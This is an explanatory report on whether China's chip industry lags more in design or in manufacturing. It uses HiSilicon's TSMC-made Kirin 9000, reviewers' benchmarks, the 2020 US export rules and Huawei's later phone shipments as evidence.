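# Chip design versus chip manufacturing in China's semiconductor lag

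## How chip design and chip manufacturing are divided

A computer chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors (electrical switches, often billions of them) and the wiring between them. Designers decide what the circuit will do and draw the pattern of every layer. Manufacturers then build those layers on silicon discs called wafers, in factories called fabs. Some companies, such as Intel, do both. Many do only one, and a chip is often designed in one country and manufactured in another.

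China's chip industry trails the world's leaders, and a widespread view is that it lags more in manufacturing, including tools and materials, than in design. The main argument for this view involves four companies. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, makes phones and telecommunications equipment, and HiSilicon is its chip-design subsidiary. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the world's largest manufacturer of other companies' chips, and SMIC is the largest such manufacturer in China. In 2020 HiSilicon released the Kirin 9000, a phone processor that TSMC made on its 5 nm process, then the most advanced in production. The same year, US export rules cut HiSilicon off from TSMC. The strength of this evidence depends on which parts of a chip's quality come from a designer like HiSilicon and which come from a manufacturer like TSMC.

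### From specification to wafer

A phone processor is a system-on-chip (SoC), which puts processor cores, graphics, a modem and other functions on one piece of silicon. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides making such a chip into thirteen stages, though in practice the stages overlap and engineers often have to return to earlier ones.

Chip design starts with a specification that sets targets for speed, power consumption, silicon area and cost, and a date by which the chip must be on sale. Architects then divide the chip into blocks and give each block an area budget. They also decide how much memory to place close to the processor cores and how much data the links between blocks must carry.

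Next, engineers describe the chip's logic in a specialised language. This code, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, specifies how data moves and changes at each tick of the chip's clock. An engineer can specify an addition in RTL without deciding which transistors will perform it or where they will sit. Testing the code, known as verification, takes more work than writing it, and Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of total project effort. Engineers test this much because a mistake that reaches the manufactured chip causes months of delay and requires a new set of masks, the stencils that carry the pattern of each layer. At the most advanced processes, a set costs tens of millions of dollars.

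Once the team has frozen the logic, physical design begins. Software converts the RTL code into a list of logic gates and their connections, choosing each gate from a catalogue of small ready-drawn circuits called a standard cell library. Other software places the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them. The team then checks that every signal arrives on time, even when the silicon comes out slow or the voltage drops, and that the layout obeys the manufacturer's geometric rules. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) reports that foundries impose more than 25,000 of these rules at 3 nm. When the layout passes, the design company sends the finished file to the manufacturer, a milestone called tapeout.

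After tapeout, the manufacturer makes the masks and builds up the chip layer by layer. Machines deposit a material, lithography tools print a pattern on it with light, and etching tools remove what the pattern leaves exposed. The first chips typically come back 8 to 12 weeks after tapeout and rarely go on sale as they are. Engineers find faults, revise the layout and pay for new masks, sometimes several times. Even in volume production, chips made from the same layout differ. Some fail, and some of the working chips reach higher clock speeds than others. Companies therefore test and sort them before sale, so a processor's advertised speed depends on manufacturing as well as design.

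### What designers need

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) treats the inputs to chip design and the inputs to fabs as separate targets for export controls, with little overlap between them.

Chip design needs highly trained engineers. In Taiwan, nearly 70% of chip-design employees hold a master's degree or higher, according to CSIS's *Strategic Importance of Continued U.S. Leadership in Chip Design*. Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software, which carries out or checks almost every step described above. Three suppliers dominate the EDA market: the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and the US-based EDA business of Germany's Siemens.

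Designers also license finished pieces of a chip's design, called "IP cores," such as a processor core from the British firm Arm or a controller for a USB port. Wong and colleagues estimate that in most modern SoCs only 20 to 30% of the RTL code is custom work; the rest consists of licensed IP cores and reused older designs.

The last input, the process design kit (PDK), comes from the manufacturer. It contains the rules, electrical models and cell data for one manufacturing process, in a form that EDA tools can use. Nobody can lay out a chip for that process without it. Foundries release PDKs only under confidentiality agreements. According to Wong and colleagues, the most important customers, such as Apple and Nvidia, get access three or more years before production and help shape the process. Ordinary customers get access later and accept the rules as they are.

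The cost of designing an advanced chip is disputed. *The global semiconductor value chain* (Kleinhans and Baisakova, 2020) puts it at more than $540 million for one 5 nm chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis considers such published figures far too high, and reports working with start-ups that spent $50 million to $75 million, including software, on leading-edge chips at TSMC's 7 nm. The two figures are for different processes and probably very different chips, but both are small compared with the cost of a fab.

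### What manufacturers need

A modern fab costs more than $15 billion, and equipment accounts for most of that. Lithography machines attract the most attention because they limit how fine a pattern the fab can print. Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print with 193 nm light, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print much finer lines in one exposure. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. SMIC has used DUV to print finer patterns by forming single layers in several steps. *Growing Challenges for the Semiconductor Design Industry* (Shivakumar, 2025) cites reports of a 5 nm chip from SMIC, though at great cost and with "tremendous inefficiencies". Kleinhans and Baisakova's October 2020 claim that EUV is essential below 7 nm therefore now looks too strong.

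Names like "7 nm" and "5 nm" refer to process nodes, or generations of manufacturing technology. A smaller number generally means smaller transistors and more of them in the same area, but the number doesn't measure any part of the chip. TSMC's "4 nm" process, for instance, is a slightly shrunken version of its 5 nm technology. Two companies' processes are not necessarily equal when they have the same number.

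Besides lithography machines, a fab needs tools for deposition, etching and inspection, mostly from American and Japanese suppliers, and chemicals with impurities of no more than about one part per billion. It also needs experience, which is harder to buy. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, can be well below 50% early in a new node's life, according to the introductory essay *How a chip is designed*. Engineers raise it by tracing defects through hundreds of process steps and adjusting those steps. Even TSMC finds this knowledge hard to transfer. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a new process has to start up close to the research staff who developed it, so Taiwan would always get new processes before the company's American fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bureaucracy and distance mean TSMC's U.S. fabs may always be behind Taiwan*.

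### Strong in one, weak in the other

Fabless companies design chips and pay other companies, called foundries, to make them. TSMC pioneered the pure foundry business. It sells no chips under its own name, as Siemens notes, so its customers need not fear it as a competitor. By 2022 it was making well over 85% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the WTO's *Global Value Chain Development Report*.

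This arrangement lets a country have excellent chip designers without equally advanced fabs, so weak manufacturing does not imply weak design. The United States is the clearest example. When Khan wrote in January 2021, American firms such as Nvidia and AMD led the world in design, but the country had no state-of-the-art foundry and had about 10% of global fab capacity.

China's industry grew lopsided in a similar way. From about the late 2000s, its design houses took their work to TSMC and other foreign foundries because SMIC was several generations behind. The size of the design sector is uncertain. Kleinhans and Baisakova give Chinese firms 15% of the fabless market in 2019, while American Affairs' *The Future of China’s Semiconductor Industry* puts the country's share of semiconductor design that year at nearly 43%. The two figures must measure different things, and market share is a poor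 guide to technical skill anyway. China's position in manufacturing is clearer. SMIC had 5% of the foundry market in 2019 against TSMC's 54%, and China's most advanced production at the start of 2021 was a small amount of 14 nm, which Khan placed three generations and six years behind the frontier. Subsidies had not closed that gap, although 65% of an initial $12.7 billion went to fabs and only 17% to designers.

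### Why a layout cannot simply move

A fabless company that loses one foundry cannot send the same file to another. The architecture and most of the RTL code carry over, but everything after that depends on the PDK. A different foundry's cells differ in size and delay, so engineers must again convert the code to gates, place and wire them, and run all the final checks. They also need versions of their licensed blocks that work on the new process. Kleinhans and Baisakova describe moving a chip from Samsung's 7 nm to TSMC's 7 nm as "almost a complete redesign", which for an advanced chip means years of work.

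The carmaker Tesla planned to have both Samsung and TSMC make its AI5 chip. In November 2025, Elon Musk said there would be two slightly different versions because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*). Tesla intends its software to run identically on both versions. The chip had reached tapeout by April 2026, according to Shaik (2026), *Elon Musk thanks Samsung for making first Tesla AI5 chip*.

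Older technologies pose the same problem. In *The chip landscape*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, stresses that there is little scope for substitution. In its example, a company that needs a second source for a power-management chip on a 40 nm process will get little use from another foundry's 40 nm process if that one is optimised for radio circuits.

A firm in HiSilicon's position that loses its foundry also loses the use of any layout it finished for that foundry. Any later chip from SMIC needs a new physical design, so comparing it with an older TSMC-made chip never perfectly isolates the effect of the factory.

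### A two-way test

Testing the claim about China requires three precise definitions. Design capability is the ability to turn a specification into a complete, manufacturable chip layout, given software, licensed blocks and a factory's design rules. Fabrication capability is the ability to make a given layout in volume at acceptable yield, speed, power and cost. The binding constraint is the input that would most improve the result if its limits were eased and the other inputs stayed the same.

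The last definition suggests an experiment. Start with a Chinese designer using a Chinese foundry. In one trial, give that designer the best foundry in the world. In another, keep the Chinese foundry and bring in the best designer. Write *Q*(designer, foundry) for the quality of the resulting chip, on whatever measure matters:

| | Chinese foundry | Best foundry |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese designer** | *Q*(C, C), the starting point | *Q*(C, B) |
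| **Best designer** | *Q*(B, C) | *Q*(B, B), the frontier |

Fabrication is the tighter constraint if *Q*(C, B) − *Q*(C, C) is larger than *Q*(B, C) − *Q*(C, C), and design is if it is smaller. The answer may depend on the measure used. For example, if a foundry could produce a fast chip but only in tiny numbers, speed and volume would have different constraints.

The Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a phone processor designed by the American company Qualcomm, ran hot when made on Samsung's 4 nm process. In 2022 Qualcomm moved the chip to TSMC's 4 nm process with its configuration essentially unchanged and sold it as the 8+ Gen 1. Smith (2022) reports in *Qualcomm Announces Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1* that the fastest core went from 3.0 to 3.2 GHz, while the other cores gained about 12% in clock speed and the graphics unit 10%. By Qualcomm's own figures, power efficiency improved by 30% when both versions ran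 at the same speed, and the saving in typical use was 15%. When Android Authority tested a phone with the new chip in its high-performance mode, peak and sustained performance both improved, but the phone reached 50°C, against 37°C with the mode off. Changing foundries therefore brought a substantial gain, even though both processes were called 4 nm, but it did not fully solve the heat problem.

The second trial is much harder to observe. A leading Western designer has little reason to use SMIC's best process while TSMC's is available, so *Q*(B, C) mostly has to be inferred. The two inputs are also less independent than the table implies. Apple, Nvidia and AMD keep dedicated teams that work with TSMC on custom cell libraries, which according to Wong and colleagues can improve a chip's performance, power and area by as much as 15% over standard libraries. TSMC in turn learns from what those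 customers build. A designer that has worked with TSMC this way for years would bring less of its advantage to SMIC than its record suggests, and SMIC has had fewer demanding customers to learn from.

### The claim as an argument

American Affairs gave an early version of the claim in 2021: before the cut-off, some of HiSilicon's phone and 5G designs were on a par with those of Western leaders such as Qualcomm. Shivakumar makes the complementary point that Huawei may be able to design highly advanced chips but that SMIC severely limits its ability to make them at scale. Set out as premises, the argument from the Kirin 9000 runs:

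1. The 2020 chip was near the frontier.
2. Its design was Chinese.
3. Its manufacture was not.
4. Huawei's results worsened when it lost the foundry.

The claim concludes from these premises that fabrication, more than design, holds China back. The third premise is well documented. The first supports the conclusion only if the Kirin also compares well with other designers' chips made on the same process, since a chip can be near the frontier because TSMC's process was ahead of everyone else's. The second has to allow for Arm's cores and American software. The US measures in the fourth affected more than the foundry. Kleinhans and Baisakova count three rounds of controls on Huawei between 2019 and October 2020, when they were writing. One round targeted Huawei's access to American EDA tools, and they expected that to make modern chip design "almost impossible" for HiSilicon. If they were right,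 some of the later decline was due to constraints on design.

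## The Kirin 9000: a Chinese design made with full foundry access

Huawei launched the Kirin 9000 on 22 October 2020 as the processor of its Mate 40 phones. In the two-way test, it is an example of *Q*(C, B), a Chinese designer working with the world's best foundry. Apple's A14, the processor of the iPhone 12, is an example of *Q*(B, B). TSMC made both chips on the same 5 nm process, so the differences between them come mostly from design, with some influence from the phones and software around them.

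### What HiSilicon put on the chip

By Huawei's count, the Kirin 9000 has 15.3 billion transistors, about 30% more than the 11.8 billion in Apple's A14. In *Huawei Announces Mate 40 Series*, a report for the hardware site AnandTech, Frumusanu (2020) attributes the difference to two design choices. HiSilicon put the 5G modem on the same chip as the processor, while the iPhone 12 has a separate modem chip. It also used 24 graphics cores, the most that Arm's Mali-G78 design allows, up from 16 cores of an older type in its previous flagship. The transistor count therefore reflects how much HiSilicon chose to include and is a poor measure of how well it designed those parts.

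The central processor (CPU) has eight cores, all designed by Arm. One Cortex-A77 runs at up to 3.13 GHz for demanding single tasks, three more A77s run at up to 2.54 GHz, and four small Cortex-A55 cores handle light work at low power. The chip also has a neural processing unit (NPU) for machine learning and an image signal processor, which turns raw camera data into pictures.

HiSilicon also sold a reduced version, the Kirin 9000E, with 22 graphics cores and one large NPU core instead of two. Frumusanu suspected that the size of the graphics processor (GPU) made this version necessary. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, and by switching off a faulty block HiSilicon could sell chips it would otherwise have thrown away. Phone-chip companies rarely do this. Supply was also limited because TSMC had stopped deliveries to Huawei in September, a month before the launch.

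### Huawei's figures and reviewers' figures

At the launch, Huawei compared the chip with the Snapdragon 865+, then Qualcomm's fastest phone processor, which TSMC made on a 7 nm process. According to Android Authority's *Kirin 9000 announced* (2020), Huawei claimed a 10% faster CPU, 52% faster graphics and 2.4 times the AI performance. It also claimed 25% better CPU efficiency and a modem with twice the download speed and five times the upload speed of Qualcomm's X55.

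Outsiders could check only some of this. Notebookcheck's *Huawei Mate 40 Pro review* reports that Huawei had blocked most benchmark apps on the phone it supplied.

The most careful CPU tests are in *The Snapdragon 888 vs The Exynos 2100* (Frumusanu, 2021), which ran the standard SPEC2006 programs and measured power at the same time. The tests included Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888 and Samsung's Exynos 2100, which reached phones a few months after the Kirin and each have one of Arm's newer Cortex-X1 cores. At the same clock frequency, the X1 in the 888 was about 24% faster than an A77 on integer programs and 29% faster on floating-point ones. The Kirin still kept up in quite a few of the programs and used significantly less power. Frumusanu credited its clock speed, which was about 10% higher than the 888's, and its "outstanding memory subsystem", meaning the caches and controllers that supply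 the cores with data.

The lead over the previous generation was small. In Geekbench scores reported by Mighty Gadget, a review blog, the Kirin beat the standard Snapdragon 865 by 4% on one core and 10% on all cores. Huawei's claim of a 10% lead over the 865+, a faster version of that chip, therefore looks overstated.

In Notebookcheck's browser tests, the Mate 40 Pro beat every other Android phone in the comparison, but the iPhone 12 Pro scored about twice as high on JetStream 2, at 161 points to 80. The phones ran different browsers, which probably explains part of the gap. On its page about the processor, Notebookcheck rates the Kirin's CPU slightly above the Snapdragon 865+ and level with Apple's A13 from 2019. That rating seems too high, since the iPhone 12 Pro's chip is only one generation newer than the A13, and one generation rarely doubles browser speed.

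Frumusanu measured graphics frame rates and power in GFXBench, a suite of test scenes. The table gives results for the most demanding scene, Aztec High. The reduced-power readings come from phones that had slowed down to limit heat, except for the Kirin's, which comes from Huawei's power-saving mode.

| Chip | Process | At peak | Frames per joule | At reduced power | Frames per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
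| Apple A14 | TSMC 5 nm | 37.4 frames/s at 5.6 W | 6.6 | 28.4 frames/s at 3.9 W | 7.2 |
| Kirin 9000 | TSMC 5 nm | 37.2 frames/s at 8.5 W | 4.4 | 23.7 frames/s at 3.4 W | 7.1 |
| Apple A13 | TSMC 7 nm | 34.0 frames/s at 6.2 W | 5.5 | 26.1 frames/s at 3.8 W | 6.8 |
| Snapdragon 888 | Samsung 5 nm | 29.8 frames/s at 8.1 W | 3.7 | 18.9 frames/s at 2.8 W | 6.7 |
| Snapdragon 865+ | TSMC 7 nm | 22.3 frames/s at 5.4 W | 4.2 | – | – |

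At its peak, the Kirin matched the A14's frame rate but used 53% more power. No phone can get rid of 8 W of heat for long, and Frumusanu called HiSilicon's decision to run the GPU that hard "a very bad choice", one that Qualcomm and Samsung then repeated. When Notebookcheck ran a 3DMark graphics test repeatedly, the Mate 40 Pro's score fell from 6,773 to 3,341, about 49% of its starting score. The iPhone 12 Pro kept 73% of its performance, and Huawei's P40 Pro, which used the previous Kirin, kept nearly all of it.

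In power-saving mode the Kirin did far better, coming within about 2% of the A14's efficiency in Aztec High. In Frumusanu's three other scenes, however, the A14 at reduced power was 16 to 30% more efficient, and even the A13, made on an older process, beat the Kirin's power-saving mode.

Huawei's 52% graphics claim was for GFXBench, but Android Authority did not say which scene. In Frumusanu's peak readings, the Kirin led the 865+ by 67% in Aztec High, 41% and 33% in two lighter scenes, and 5% in the oldest. The claim is therefore plausible for short bursts in a demanding scene. When the Kirin heated up and slowed down, it drew 5.4 W, the same as the 865+, and its lead in Aztec High fell to 23%. Some of that remaining lead must have come from the newer manufacturing process.

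Other reviewers ranked the chip lower. In Android Authority's *2021 SoC showdown* (2021), the A14 narrowly won the site's own speed test, followed by the Snapdragon 888, the Exynos 2100 and the Kirin 9000. The site did not see the 52% graphics lead in its tests, though it thought the four chips were closer than rivals had been in years. Phone settings may explain some of the disagreement between reviewers. Notebookcheck's 3DMark score dropped by about a third with Huawei's performance mode switched off. The chip also did badly on processor-heavy parts of the test that used Vulkan, a newer graphics interface, which Notebookcheck blamed on Huawei's drivers.

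### Whose design was it?

HiSilicon developed the Balong modem itself. The NPU used Huawei's own Da Vinci architecture, and the image processor was Huawei's sixth generation. HiSilicon also handled integration, which meant choosing the blocks, sizing the caches, connecting everything to memory and producing a layout that TSMC could manufacture.

HiSilicon licensed the Kirin 9000's CPU cores and GPU from Arm. It needed EDA software and TSMC's process design kit for the physical design, and TSMC manufactured the chip.

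Much of this borrowing was normal for the industry. Android Authority's specifications allow a comparison with the three main rivals:

| | Kirin 9000 | Apple A14 | Snapdragon 888 | Exynos 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CPU cores** | Arm | Apple | Arm | Arm |
| **Graphics** | Arm | Apple | Qualcomm | Arm |
| **5G modem** | HiSilicon, on the chip | Qualcomm, separate chip | Qualcomm, on the chip | Samsung, on the chip |
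| **Foundry** | TSMC | TSMC | Samsung | Samsung |

Apple designed the best CPU cores and bought its modem from Qualcomm. Qualcomm designed its own graphics and modem but licensed its CPU cores. The Kirin's mix of in-house and licensed designs most resembles that of Samsung, which had just stopped designing its own CPU cores. *Qualcomm Snapdragon 888 in the Xiaomi Mi 11*, by the teardown company TechInsights, describes Arm as the basic supplier of CPU and GPU blocks for Qualcomm, Apple and HiSilicon. That description is too broad, since Apple designs its own cores and Qualcomm its own graphics.

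This report's definition of design capability takes software, licensed blocks and a factory's design rules as given. By that definition, the Kirin 9000 was a Chinese design and the second premise of the argument holds. A stricter definition that required the designer to have invented the main computing blocks would exclude a large part of the Kirin and much of the Snapdragon 888.

A more awkward problem with the evidence is that reviewers mostly measured the CPU and GPU, which are Arm's designs. The public comparisons of the modem and the NPU, the parts most clearly designed by Huawei, came largely from Huawei itself. Notebookcheck found good reception in everyday use but did not test the modem's claimed speeds. Android Authority warned that AI performance depends heavily on the task, so a single multiple such as 2.4 means little. The memory subsystem is an exception, because Frumusanu could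 see its effect in independent tests.

### What the process contributed

The Kirin 9000 and the Snapdragon 865+ have almost the same CPU. Both use one fast A77, three slower A77s and four A55s, at very similar clock speeds. The most important difference is that TSMC made the Kirin at 5 nm and the 865+ at 7 nm. From this, Frumusanu concluded at the launch that most of Huawei's claimed 25% gain in CPU efficiency should come from the process. This was an inference from the specifications, made before anyone outside Huawei had tested the chip, but it is a good one because the core designs are nearly identical. The claimed gain is therefore better evidence about TSMC's manufacturing than about HiSilicon's design.

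The comparison with the Snapdragon 888 has a similar weakness. Qualcomm had moved from TSMC to Samsung for that chip, and Samsung's 5 nm process performed poorly. The 888's middle cores ran at the same clock speed as the 865's and should have used about as much power, but they used about 25% more. AnandTech's *Conclusion & End Remarks*, the closing part of the same set of tests, attributed the Kirin's lower power to TSMC's "quite superior" 5 nm process. HiSilicon used an older Arm core than Qualcomm but a better manufacturing process, and the two differences roughly cancelled out in some programs. Similar results in those programs therefore don't show that the two design teams did equally well, because some of the Kirin's performance came from TSMC's work.

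No Qualcomm chip from 2020 allows a clean comparison with the Kirin 9000, because the Snapdragon 865+ was made on an older process and the Snapdragon 888 on a worse one. Only Apple's A14 shared the Kirin's process, and it had a faster CPU and, in most conditions, more efficient graphics. But that gap largely reflects the difference between Apple's cores and Arm's. Qualcomm's chips trailed Apple's too, and AnandTech thought Qualcomm was "nowhere near" closing the gap.

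A company that licenses a core from Arm can still implement it well or badly, because it must choose the caches, lay out the core and connect it to memory. The Snapdragon 888 and Exynos 2100 have the same types of CPU core and were made on the same Samsung process, yet in Frumusanu's tests the 888's fastest core was slightly quicker and used 10% less power. AnandTech attributed this to weaker physical design by Samsung's chip division. No rival chip in these tests had an A77 made on TSMC's 5 nm process, so nobody could isolate how well HiSilicon had implemented the core in the Kirin 9000.

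However, an earlier review, *HiSilicon Kirin 960* (Humrick, 2017), praised HiSilicon's skill. It called the Kirin 950, an older chip that TSMC had made on a 16 nm process, "one of the best, if not the best" implementations of Arm's designs that AnandTech had seen. At that time, HiSilicon was competing using cores that any other company could license.

### How near was "near the frontier"?

In 2020, the Telecoms.com article *Huawei somehow made enough Kirin 9000 chips to launch a new phone* stated that "by all accounts" Kirin chips competed well with the best from Qualcomm, Apple and Samsung. The evidence for this is much stronger for some parts of the chip than for others.

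HiSilicon clearly adopted new manufacturing processes early. The Kirin 9000 was the second 5 nm phone chip to ship, after the A14, and Frumusanu did not expect a third in 2020. Early adoption is partly due to the early access large customers get, but it also takes skill, because an early customer designs its chip while the foundry is still changing the process.

Integration is another clear strength. HiSilicon had combined a processor and a 5G modem in 2019, in the Kirin 990 5G. *Introducing the Kirin 990 5G* (Yang and Wegner, 2019) describes that chip as a single component made by TSMC. Qualcomm's flagship processors of 2020 still needed a separate modem chip, and Apple had no 5G modem of its own. The modem was near the frontier in that few companies could make one and fewer had put it on a flagship processor. The claim that it was faster than its rivals comes only from Huawei.

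The Kirin 9000's graphics processor was among the fastest at its peak but lagged the leaders in sustained performance. HiSilicon reached that peak speed by buying the largest configuration that Arm sold, relying more on spending than on invention. The choice surprised Frumusanu because the company had usually put cost ahead of maximum performance.

The CPU gives the weakest support. HiSilicon used Arm's A77 when the newer A78 and X1 were about to appear in rival chips. The year before, it had skipped the A77 and kept the older A76 in the Kirin 990. Huawei explained in 2019 that the A77 suited 5 nm better than 7 nm, and that the company cared more about battery life. Android Authority thought this reasonable but not wholly convincing, and by 2020 described Huawei as about a year behind Arm's latest cores. Frumusanu blamed the lag on HiSilicon's product calendar, which rarely matched Arm's.

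IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei introduces 5G-ready (7nm process) mobile chipset* describes HiSilicon's 2018 chip, the Kirin 980, as the first SoC with Arm's A76 core. The Kirin 9000's use of an older core in 2020 therefore looks like a matter of timing and priorities rather than an inability to use newer ones. But neither chip is evidence that HiSilicon could have designed a competitive phone CPU core from scratch, and Apple's lead in that area was large enough to matter. HiSilicon's own CPU and GPU cores appeared in the Kirin 9000 family only with the later, SMIC-made 9000S, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials*.

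The first premise therefore holds for the Kirin 9000 as a complete product. The chip was competitive with the best Android phone chips of its time, though its manufacturing process helped somewhat. The premise fails if "the frontier" means Apple's CPU cores.

### One company and a country

HiSilicon was only one company, and perhaps an exceptional one, but its record shows that the Kirin 9000 was not a lucky chip. In August 2018 it announced the Kirin 980, a 7 nm phone processor with 6.9 billion transistors, shortly before Apple presented its own. Fortune (2018) noted that Huawei was the first to present such a chip but may not have been the first to develop one, and Huawei's phones with it were not due until mid-October. Huawei was later the only customer for N7+, TSMC's first process to use EUV, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026).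 With the 990 5G in 2019 and the 9000 in 2020, HiSilicon had worked at or close to TSMC's newest process for three years running.

In the first quarter of 2020, HiSilicon became the first company based in China to enter the world's top ten semiconductor suppliers by sales, according to IC Insights' *HiSilicon First China-Based Semi Supplier to be Ranked in Top-10* (2020). It rose five places to tenth, with sales 54% higher than a year earlier. The only other fabless companies in the ranking were Broadcom, Qualcomm and Nvidia. HiSilicon's share of TSMC's sales had grown from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2019, and together with Apple it accounted for 37%.

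These figures measure Huawei's success as much as HiSilicon's. Over 90% of HiSilicon's sales went to its parent, so its rank rose when Huawei sold more phones and network equipment. Qualcomm had to persuade independent phone makers to choose its chips, while HiSilicon had a guaranteed buyer with the money to pay for early access to TSMC. Other Chinese designers mostly lacked such a parent, so HiSilicon's rank is not evidence of how good they were.

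The objection is weaker against the comparison between design and manufacturing, because the evidence on manufacturing also comes largely from one company, SMIC. HiSilicon is the right designer to look at if the question is how far the best Chinese firm in each activity had got by 2020. Its CPU cores were about a year behind Arm's newest, and its chips reached TSMC's latest process within weeks of Apple's. Khan estimated that China's most advanced manufacturing was six years behind at the start of 2021.

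## Huawei after losing TSMC: how soon the loss hurt

The last premise of the argument from the Kirin 9000 is that Huawei's results worsened when it lost the foundry. A rough test is to compare Huawei's sales before and after the 2020 cut-off. Several other important things changed at the same time, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the difference the cut-off caused. But the rules took effect on known dates, and the other possible causes would have reduced sales in different places and at different times, so the evidence can partly separate their effects.

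### How a US rule reached a factory in Taiwan

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to send them goods covered by US export controls. The listing did less than officials had hoped. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, American companies such as Intel and Qualcomm kept selling Huawei many chips that they made outside the United States, because the controls did not cover them. HiSilicon also used American software to design replacements for American chips, and had foreign foundries make the replacements. Industry sources told CSIS that US suppliers were losing sales because of these replacements, not as a direct result of the listing.

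On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Under the text in the Federal Register (2020), a chip made in Taiwan came under US law if three things were true:

1. The factory used equipment that was essential to making the chip and was itself a direct product of certain US technology or software. Testing machines counted, and so did machines built outside the United States.
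2. Huawei or a listed affiliate, such as HiSilicon, had developed the design.
3. The manufacturer knew that the chip was going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.

The Kirin 9000 met all three conditions, so TSMC needed a US licence to deliver it, even though neither the buyer nor the seller was American. Officials reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial. Another clause covered HiSilicon's designs if it had produced them with controlled EDA software.

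TSMC could not realistically avoid the rule by replacing its American machines. On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (16 July 2020), an analyst asked whether anyone could build an advanced fab without American content in the next five to ten years. C.C. Wei replied that this would be extremely difficult and that TSMC was not working on it.

The rule still let TSMC ship chips already in production on 15 May without a licence until 14 September, a period of 122 days that press reports rounded to 120. In the July call, TSMC said it had taken no new Huawei orders and started no new Huawei production since 15 May, and did not plan to ship the company wafers after the deadline. TSMC was already filling the capacity freed by losing Huawei, one of its largest customers, with other customers' chips, and still expected its sales to grow by more than 20% in 2020.

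Huawei had no such replacement. On 7 August Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, confirmed that the Mate 40 would be the last phone with Huawei's most advanced processor. According to Caixin's *Huawei Says Supply of Flagship Chipsets to End Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020), he regretted that Huawei had invested in developing chips but not in manufacturing them. Yu had an interest in blaming the sanctions, but his account matches the timetable.

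### The August rule and bought-in chips

The May rule left a large gap because it applied only to chips that Huawei or its affiliates had designed. Huawei could still buy processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer that also uses TSMC. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Fortune in August 2020 that he expected MediaTek to ship Huawei many more processors. He thought Huawei's engineers would need time to get the best performance from them, so the company's next phones would probably be somewhat worse at first.

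A second rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), closed this gap on 17 August. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, dropped the condition about who had designed the chip. Chips from any factory that used the specified US technology now needed a licence if Huawei was the buyer or end user, or if they would go into something Huawei made or ordered. The bureau also wanted to stop Huawei from using a foundry's design rules, developed with US software, to get its own chips made.

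The Bureau of Industry and Security refused requests to move the deadline to November and to exempt older processes such as 28 nm. The rule also affected chips that Huawei bought from other companies rather than getting from HiSilicon. Until 14 September, suppliers of these chips could deliver what was already in production, which gave them four weeks, compared with four months for TSMC. *‘A real uphill battle’* (Chan, 2020) states that Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean companies that supplied Huawei with memory chips, reportedly said they would stop deliveries on 15 September.

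US officials still considered licences case by case for chips that could support only equipment below the 5G level, such as 4G phones. Qualcomm later obtained such a licence, and Huawei's flagship phones of 2021 included models with a Snapdragon processor limited to 4G. CSIS cites a Reuters analysis that found 113 approved licences, worth $61 billion, for suppliers' shipments to Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021. Suppliers may not have delivered everything the licences covered, but Huawei clearly still had access to some foreign chips.

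The August rule makes the study harder to interpret. Without it, Huawei could have sold phones with MediaTek processors, and would probably have lost far fewer sales when TSMC stopped making HiSilicon's chips. In September, Huawei lost access to nearly all advanced foreign-made chips, whoever had designed them. The damage is still evidence about Chinese manufacturing, since no foundry in China could replace those chips, but it overstates how much HiSilicon's own designs were worth to Huawei.

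### Phone shipments before and after

The market research firm Canalys counts phones when manufacturers deliver them to shops and distributors. The table gives its figures for Huawei, in millions of phones. The 2020 figures include Honor, a cheaper brand that Huawei agreed to sell that November, and the 2021 figures do not.

| Quarter | Worldwide | Change on a year earlier | World rank | Mainland China | Change on a year earlier |
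|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2020 | 49.0 | – | 2 | – | – |
| Q2 2020 | 55.8 | −5% | 1 | over 39 | +8% |
| Q3 2020 | 51.7 | −23% | 2 | 34.2 | −18% |
| Q4 2020 | 32.0 | – | 6 | 18.8 | −44% |
| Q1 2021 | 18.6 | −62% | 7 | 14.9 | – |
| Q2 2021 | – | – | – | under 6.9 | – |

Huawei became the world's largest phone maker for the first time in the quarter when the May rule took effect. By the fourth quarter it had fallen to sixth, its first time outside the top five in six years, according to Canalys' *Apple takes global smartphone top spot as iPhone 12 demand surges*. The research firm IDC ranked it fifth that quarter and put the fall in its shipments at 42.4%, according to Caixin's *Apple, Xiaomi Take Bite Out of Huawei’s Withering Smartphone Share* (2021). Canalys' *Global smartphone market Q1 2021* (2021) ranks Huawei seventh, in a market that had grown by 27% in a year. Huawei had shipped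 49 million phones a year earlier, according to Canalys figures quoted by SiliconANGLE (2021).

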